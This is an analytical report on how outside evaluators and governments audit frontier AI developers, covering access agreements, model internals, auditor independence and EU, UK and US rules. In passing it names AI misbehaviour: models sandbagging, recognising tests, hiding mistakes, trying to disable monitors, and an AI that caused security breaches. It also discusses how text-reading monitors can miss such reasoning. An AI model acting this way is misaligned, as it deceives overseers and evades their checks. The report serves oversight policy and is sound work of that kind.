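| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models; the tests and their results; safety case documents; approved staff | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
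| Goodfire | Known risks and unusual behaviour during training, studied through model internals | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including internal signals from training | Some findings as the work goes on; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are much better than the summer's. If Apollo's six staff work full time, they will have about two person-years, compared with less than one person-month for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, whereas that inquiry had seven fixed questions. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to let METR do a broader assessment of its monitors, though they have not settled the scope.

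The audits are still narrow in scope. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed work is narrower. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss something in a model used only inside the company, it may be unable to tell the public. Developers run their newest models internally first, so this restriction could cover the most important results.

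Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential to the agreement. Within three weeks, Apollo had publicly described those limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

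### Which agreements cover model internals

Access to a checkpoint can mean holding the weights or just running the model. For Apollo it means sending queries, and for METR it means sampling, which is much the same thing. The published descriptions of the agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce don't mention activations, steering or possession of the weights.

Apollo's agreement gives it more access to information about training than to the models themselves. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, some of its access to training information is close to AL3, the highest level, because it includes datasets and detailed results from training runs. Its access to the models, as described, is closer to AL1. Apollo could find out that OpenAI had rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, but it would have only the model's outputs and written reasoning to judge whether the model had learned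 to hide them.

This matters most for the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo can check whether such reasoning appears in the chain of thought when a model misbehaves. If it doesn't, Apollo will have shown that a monitor that reads text can miss the reasoning, but not whether an activation probe would have caught it. OpenAI uses these probes in its own monitoring, so a complete test of the claim would include them. The announcements don't specify whether Apollo's access to "monitoring systems" includes the probes' alarms.

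### Goodfire's work on internals

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to analyse models during training. IT之家 calls this work model forensics (模型取证), which means examining a model's internal computations for known risks and for behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

The internal signals from training almost certainly include activations, because Goodfire's probes and sparse autoencoders can't work without them. No one has disclosed whether Goodfire's staff can hold copies of the weights or steer the models. Steering could help them find the cause of a fault, so they would have good reason to want it. Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and points out that nobody has defined "deep access".

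Monitoring a training run gives Goodfire activations from many checkpoints rather than only the finished model, so it can see when a signal appears and look up what OpenAI was rewarding at the time. It can also measure how the model's representations drift.

Ai2, a non-profit, publishes its models' training data along with their weights. In September, it described how Goodfire had used these materials to predict how one stage of training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes that preserved the model's other gains. To repeat this at OpenAI, Goodfire would need the training examples as well as the activations. OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes training data, but its description of Goodfire's work doesn't mention any.

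This is a poor example of an audit because of its purpose. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Apollo, by contrast, is to assess four claims and publish two reports. Goodfire has promised to share what it learns, but its announced task does not include publicly judging any claim. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could improve OpenAI's models considerably while giving outsiders little reason to trust them.

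Later audits could also become harder if OpenAI trains its models against the signals that Goodfire finds, because an auditor's probes for those signals may then stop working. Goodfire is open about wanting to use interpretability in this way. When it announced an earlier funding round, it wrote that its tools can "instruct and shape models" as well as study them. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling later auditors which internal signals had influenced training.

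### The dispute over Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, doesn't think the November agreements provide it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo can talk to staff OpenAI approved, but if anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

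Two former OpenAI employees agree with her. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired around the same time, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

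OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right that these terms fall short of the pledge, since an ordinary employee can approach a colleague without permission and doesn't lose access after six weeks. How much the shortfall matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Apollo can test whether a checkpoint tries to disable a monitor without access to Slack, but it might well need something like Slack to find out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because staff may have discussed an incident that nobody formally recorded.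 The lack of open access to staff also makes it hard to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments was designed to check this.

Activations have hardly come up in this argument, but a full version of what Altman promised would include them. An employee who studies a model's internals can presumably record its activations.

### Too few people

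In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

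Six people working full time could examine a few models thoroughly. Together they have nearly 1,000 hours a month, while the blue team in the sandbagging game had 48 hours per model. But they could not also read every incident report and follow each training run at a company that releases models every few months.

METR also has a lot of other work. Its publications from 22 September to 5 November include a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report, the results of the OpenAI pilot and written testimony to the US Senate. Demand will grow further, because the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

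AI agents can do some of the reading, with mixed results. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The risk of missing such errors would be greater with activations, because most researchers can check an agent's summary of a transcript against the text, but far fewer can tell whether it has misread a probe.

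People with those skills mostly learned them at the companies they would now audit. Goodfire's team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This experience helps auditors know where to look, but they may also have friends or career prospects at a former employer, or own shares in it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

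An evaluator also has to protect what it learns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A small organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target, and security work takes staff time away from evaluations.

### Who pays, and who chooses

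Money seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a grey-box audit costs roughly $1 million, so this would pay for about 70 audits, although METR also has research to fund. METR says that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR could probably afford to work without the free tokens, but it needs a developer's permission to evaluate an unreleased model, so control over access gives a developer more influence over METR than free tokens do.

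Companies that sell model evaluations have more potential conflicts of interest. Anthropic is working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer, whatever its staff think of a particular model. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since its website promotes a product called Watcher.

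Anthropic invested in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in 2025. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's share was $1 million. A stake of that size is unlikely to affect Goodfire's judgement, but it means OpenAI has let a company partly owned by its main rival study its training runs.

Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is stronger. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, as OpenAI tried to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. The price they discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's summary, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. This gives Goodfire a commercial reason to protect its reputation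 for independence, but it also makes OpenAI a likely customer as well as a possible buyer.

Developers' power to choose their auditors is a deeper problem than fees and shareholdings, which can be disclosed. Experts told Reuters that they worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. If a developer stops working with the evaluators who cause it the most trouble, those who remain will on average be easier on it, even if each of them is honest. Evaluators may also soften a finding to avoid losing access.

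Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, asked in Fortune who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would benefit if developers had to use accredited auditors. Accreditation would let an outside body set minimum standards of competence and independence, but would not stop a developer from choosing the accredited firm it prefers.

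### Whether employees will talk

Evaluators depend on staff to tell them what the documents leave out, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October may have made staff more cautious. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives both sides. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email, which she describes as a mistake she reported within minutes.

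OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, an OpenAI employee who receives a question from Apollo now has a reason to check with a manager before answering.

Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent confirmation, before it can publish what an employee tells it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means that Apollo may be unable to publish something important that an employee reveals, unless it left traces that Apollo can access. White-box access could help. If an employee told Apollo that a model recognises a certain test, Apollo could look for this in the model's activations and publish the result without an attestation.

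### What evaluators want and what developers offer

METR published its proposals on staff interviews, publication and redactions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. In another proposal that month, METR said researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI had set out its own terms in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these terms cover four areas of assessment and seven principles, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

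| What evaluators ask for | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as with colleagues | Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI selects, and may suggest others |
| Timely publication | No approval needed | OpenAI redacts confidential information first and has time to fix problems |
| Openness about redactions and limits | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
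| Code and infrastructure like an employee's | Systems similar to those of internal risk teams | Selected code, data and tools for an agreed question |
| Activations (Apollo's request in May) | Undisclosed | Implied for Goodfire; not mentioned for the others |

The two sides disagree more about access than about openness. Apollo at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic can both tell readers when a redaction weakens a conclusion, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims a right to suppress a finding for being unfavourable. In June, by contrast, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its short post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

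Delaying publication to allow repairs is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about a model's motives, which doesn't help attackers and which users may want to know about immediately. A fixed limit, such as 30 or 90 days, would prevent a developer from citing repairs to postpone publication indefinitely. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods and a procedure for resolving disputes. The value of that procedure depends largely on who decides the disputes, because if OpenAI does, an auditor can only ask the same company to reconsider.

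### How to tell whether an audit was independent

No single contract term can establish an auditor's independence. One sign of it is that the auditor keeps its access after publishing an unfavourable finding. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. If Anthropic keeps METR in the third tier and lets it expand its team, that will be better evidence of independence than anything in the agreement. Such evidence is still imperfect, because the public rarely hears about audits that a developer declined to arrange.

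An audit report could also list every request the auditor made, whether the developer granted it, and the reason for any refusal. The list need not reveal secrets. An entry might read "activations from the middle layers of the final checkpoint: refused, intellectual property". Readers could then see whether the developer had refused minor conveniences or the evidence most likely to expose a problem. Apollo's right to describe the questions it could not assess is a step towards this.

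The report should give more detail about white-box evidence, because the developer can influence it at more points. The report should specify who chose the model version, the layers and the test transcripts, who built the probe, and who set the alarm threshold. If OpenAI supplied all of these and an assessor only ran the test, the result would be little more than OpenAI's own evaluation, observed by an outsider. An assessor who built a separate probe and kept its training examples secret would have much stronger evidence, even with access to only one layer.

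Someone other than the developer should also be able to choose who repeats the work. A body with no stake in the result could pick a second auditor at random from a list of qualified ones, give it the same access and compare the verdicts. Because there are few interpretability specialists, this would be practical only for the most important findings. If auditors picked this way were consistently harsher than those the developer had chosen, readers would have good reason to discount the verdicts of the developer's auditors.

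## Government testing bodies, and whether access should rest on agreement or law

Governments could appoint auditors or use their own staff, so that developers no longer decide who examines them. Three public bodies could do this for frontier models. The UK's AISI has published much research on model internals, but it can test a company's model only if the company agrees. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access but few staff to exercise it. The US centre has a small budget, no permanent director and no legal right to examine a model.

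### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced its team working on model internals in *Why we're working on white box control*. The team's early probes for sandbagging were less accurate on an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters than on one with 8 billion, even on simple tasks, and the researchers did not yet know why. Frontier models are probably much larger still, so AISI has good reason to want to repeat such experiments on them.

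There is no public evidence that AISI has studied a closed model's activations. To check whether models had already sandbagged in AISI's past tests, the team searched the transcripts for written reasoning about underperforming, which required only text, and found none. AISI's later sandbagging game used open models, and its reported inquiry into Claude Mythos 5 relied on text. AISI may have studied a closed model's activations without publishing the results, but its known white-box work is on models that anyone can download.

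AISI's access to closed models depends on voluntary agreements with developers, who usually let it test models before release. This arrangement partly broke down on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the US.

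Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro. The reports don't establish that the White House also asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

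In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of US policy that followed lobbying by Narayan. He did not promise that the reversal would last, and told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express notes that he didn't list all the models AISI was testing, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

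The episode was short, but it coincided with several important releases. ITPro's two articles name five models as new that month or just before it, and AISI is known to have tested only one of them, GPT-6 Astra, before release. The October announcement restored access to models, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that this includes access to their activations.

### The US centre

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

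Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is to spend over two years.

This also explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million. The sources roughly agree on AISI's funding and differ only on whether to count the loan.

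Either way, the centre could afford very little white-box auditing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with full white-box access costs several million dollars a year, so the centre's whole budget would cover perhaps three developers. H.R. 9363, a bill that the House science committee has approved, would raise the budget to $20 million and give the centre a basis in law. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

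The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, then became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

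Meanwhile, the White House has taken closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, which it lacks. According to Transformer, the centre played only a marginal part in the decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's models in June.

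The administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, so outsiders can't judge its recent work. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have found nothing, or the developers may not have published what it found.

None of these accounts mentions work on model internals. The centre probably has people who could do it, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. It could also practise without any developer's permission, because its tasks include evaluating foreign models and several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights.

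### The EU AI Office and other countries

Counts of the AI Office's staff vary with which employees they include. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from the summer, gives a total of about 145. It cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and adds that this work will probably require more than 150 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

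On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, the EU announced that its AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. If they all join the 36 in the evaluation unit, it will have about half the staff that Dagens PS considers necessary. But the two figures are so close that the reports may partly describe the same people.

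The Office also gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. None of these sources gives the number of staff or panel members who can analyse a model's internals. Dagens PS reports that recruiting more will be slow because EU salaries are fixed and AI companies pay far better. The Office also has other duties to staff, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns it against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control.

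Japan and Singapore also have safety institutes, and both belong to an international network that governments formed in 2024. The network's joint exercises have mostly tested what models write in different languages and how AI agents behave. Singapore's institute also took part in Google DeepMind's enclave pilot, which tested a closed model's answers. There is no public sign that either institute has examined the internals of a closed frontier model.

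### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires their providers, usually the developers, to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't mention activations or require an outside evaluator.

The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), entitles evaluation teams to "adequate access", including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Logits are the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token. Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign to also give independent external evaluators adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4".

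The wording on activations also applies to outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute reads the appendices this way in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo Research and AVERI, however, describe Appendix 3.4 as a standard for in-house evaluators and want official guidance on what outside evaluators should receive. The cross-reference in Appendix 3.5 supports the reading that includes outside evaluators.

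How much the wording requires of a company is less clear. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, which on its own would make access to activations compulsory. But "as appropriate" lets a company argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need it. That argument would be fair for a test of whether a model can answer questions on pathogens, but weaker for a test of sandbagging, because Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. The argument would be especially hard to make for a company that steers its own models to suppress test recognition, since it uses internal access itself.

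The Code also has two exceptions under which a company needs no outside evaluator at all:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

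The second exception could matter for white-box work because few people have the skills for it. A company could also avoid the problem by hiring an evaluator who is qualified in a risk such as biological risk and never asks for activations. The Code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk and experience with evaluations, but not expertise in interpretability.

Evaluators get some protection, because a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. This would help to keep test questions out of training data. In return, evaluators must have suitable security procedures and protect commercial secrets.

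All this binds only companies that choose to rely on the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and Meta has refused to sign. The Code's objectives, reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, also state that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. External evaluators' access to activations therefore depends on a qualified promise by the companies that signed. The AI Office can consider a broken promise when it judges whether a company has met Article 55, but the Code gives evaluators no power to insist on access if a company refuses.

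### The Commission's own power to look inside

The European Commission has a much stronger right of access than the evaluators do. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and providers must supply it or face a fine.

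The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that this can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The relevant article doesn't use the word "activations", but inspecting the state of a running model would naturally include reading its activations, and modifying that state would include steering. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could do both anyway.

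Three other provisions address problems that auditors have had under private contracts. Evaluators may be given as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

The Commission also chooses the experts. A provider may object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but can't veto the appointment. In judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any provider, including the one under investigation, in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply to white-box audits. METR, Apollo and Goodfire, for example, all signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into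 account, but doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has one. If the Commission did exclude them all, it would lose many of the people best qualified to do the work. It could turn to academics on its scientific panel, though they may never have worked on a frontier-scale model.

Article 92 doesn't provide for routine audits before release. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then act only to judge compliance when the provider's written information was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of the system, since the Office has to learn what a model can do before judging whether the provider is meeting its obligations.

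The European Commission's AI Office has begun enforcing the EU AI Act by sending its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers and dealt with the requests directly, so the earlier date is probably right. Some of the questions were about independent external evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the requests.

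If the answers are inadequate, the Office can move on to an evaluation under Article 92. Neither account mentions such an evaluation so far. A provider that obstructs one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What American rules require

No American rule identified for this report gives outside auditors a right to see a model's activations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The report published with a new model must describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by stating that it used none.

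SB 53 could still affect access indirectly, because it requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer wrote in its framework that outside evaluators would receive activations before each major release, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. Developers can therefore make a voluntary commitment binding by putting it in their framework, but the risk of a fine is also a reason to keep commitments vague.

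New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, requiring safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 sets up a team in the Defense Department to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses, and section 1535 creates a committee to study the future of advanced AI. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that the government could use these provisions to set standards for evaluating models before it buys them for high-stakes uses. As a large buyer, the department could require access to activations in its contracts without any new law. But this would help only where the developer wanted the contract, and the department would have no obvious duty to tell the public what it found.

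The proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and other House members introduced on 23 July, would go further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size and include independent audits. The auditors would be licensed "independent verification organizations". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. None of the related bills that had cleared the science committee had reached the House floor. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor.

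The published summaries don't mention model internals, and that may be deliberate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved poor in practice. That threat would give verifiers some reason to ask for activations if activations were useful. However, if developers choose their own verifiers, they may prefer the one that asks for the least access. The government might also revoke a licence only after a bad audit had done harm. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more tools to act early.

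Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to outside audits in the White House accord of 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor is meant to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

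This wording covers the company's safeguards and doesn't require the auditor to examine the model. It could still lead to some white-box work, because OpenAI's monitoring begins with activation probes, and an auditor can't properly test the monitoring without testing the probes. But the accord doesn't oblige OpenAI to allow such work.

The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the document has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Reuters has since reported a deadline of 31 December for hiring an external auditor, but a company that misses it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

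| Rule or agreement | Who must act | Who gets access | What it provides on internals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | No outsider is specified | Nothing explicit; evaluations must reflect the state of the art | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | A provider whose model the Commission evaluates | The Commission or experts it appoints | Can include weights and inspecting or modifying the running model | In force; the first information requests went out in August |
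| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Companies that signed | Independent external evaluators | Activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| UK agreements | Companies that agreed | AISI | Terms unpublished; no known access to closed models' activations | Voluntary; access restored in October |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nothing; developers describe their use of outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
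| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nothing | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US defence act, sections 1533 and 1535 | The Defense Department | No outside auditor | Nothing explicit; the department could add terms to its contracts | Law since December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The largest developers | Licensed verifiers | Not mentioned in published summaries | Awaiting a committee hearing as of September |
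| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor or evaluator | Nothing explicit | Signed in September; not legally binding |

### The case for a legal right

The strongest argument for a mandate is that developers could not withdraw access at will. AISI lost access to several models within a month, and its agreements gave it no remedy. Even a small risk at each release adds up. If each release had an independent 10% chance of being withheld, AISI would have a 65% chance of missing at least one of the next ten. A developer might also be most inclined to withhold the model it was most worried about.

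However, a British law might not have prevented the gap in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. But if the US government forbade a company to hand over its model, the company would have to break American law or leave the British market, and if it left, AISI still wouldn't have the model. Such an order is possible, since in June the US temporarily banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models. The EU faces the same difficulty. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

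Foreign laws therefore protect access well if a developer withdraws its cooperation, but much less well if the developer's own government objects. A US mandate, which Congress has not yet passed, would be the most secure basis for access because most leading developers are American.

Another advantage of a legal right is that it can take the choice of auditor away from the developer, as the EU's rules do. A company that voluntarily opens its models to auditors also accepts a cost and a security risk that its rivals can avoid, and a law removes that disadvantage by applying to them all. This may be one reason Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Legal duties of confidentiality could also reassure developers. The experts the Commission appoints must protect business secrets under EU law, and lose the appointment if their security proves inadequate.

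### The case for relying on agreements

Access can be arranged faster by agreement than by law. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and it was testing unreleased models well before August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand access to one. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with embedded evaluators within about two months of promising them.

Speed will remain a problem for the EU even now that its powers are in force. If the AI Office took two months to request and read documents, a month to consult the Board and order access, a month to get the tools working, and a month to run its tests, the developer might have released another model before the five months were up. A law could avoid this by giving auditors access before every major release, but Article 92 doesn't require that.

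The effect of a law on trust is harder to assess. White-box auditors need a lot of help from a developer's engineers, who know how the model runs and which layers have proved informative. Under an agreement, the developer may give that help freely, because AISI finds weaknesses that the developer wants to fix. If the auditor's findings could lead to a fine, the developer would have reason to send every answer through its lawyers and to provide only what the order specified. But developers are cautious under agreements as well. OpenAI decides which staff Apollo can speak to, although Apollo has no power to fine it. A law might damage cooperation less than its opponents fear, because cooperation may already be limited.

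Another objection is that a law would commit auditors to immature methods. This is a good argument against requiring a particular test, but a law can give auditors access and let them choose the method, as Article 92 does. Access to activations would still be useful if a better method replaced probes.

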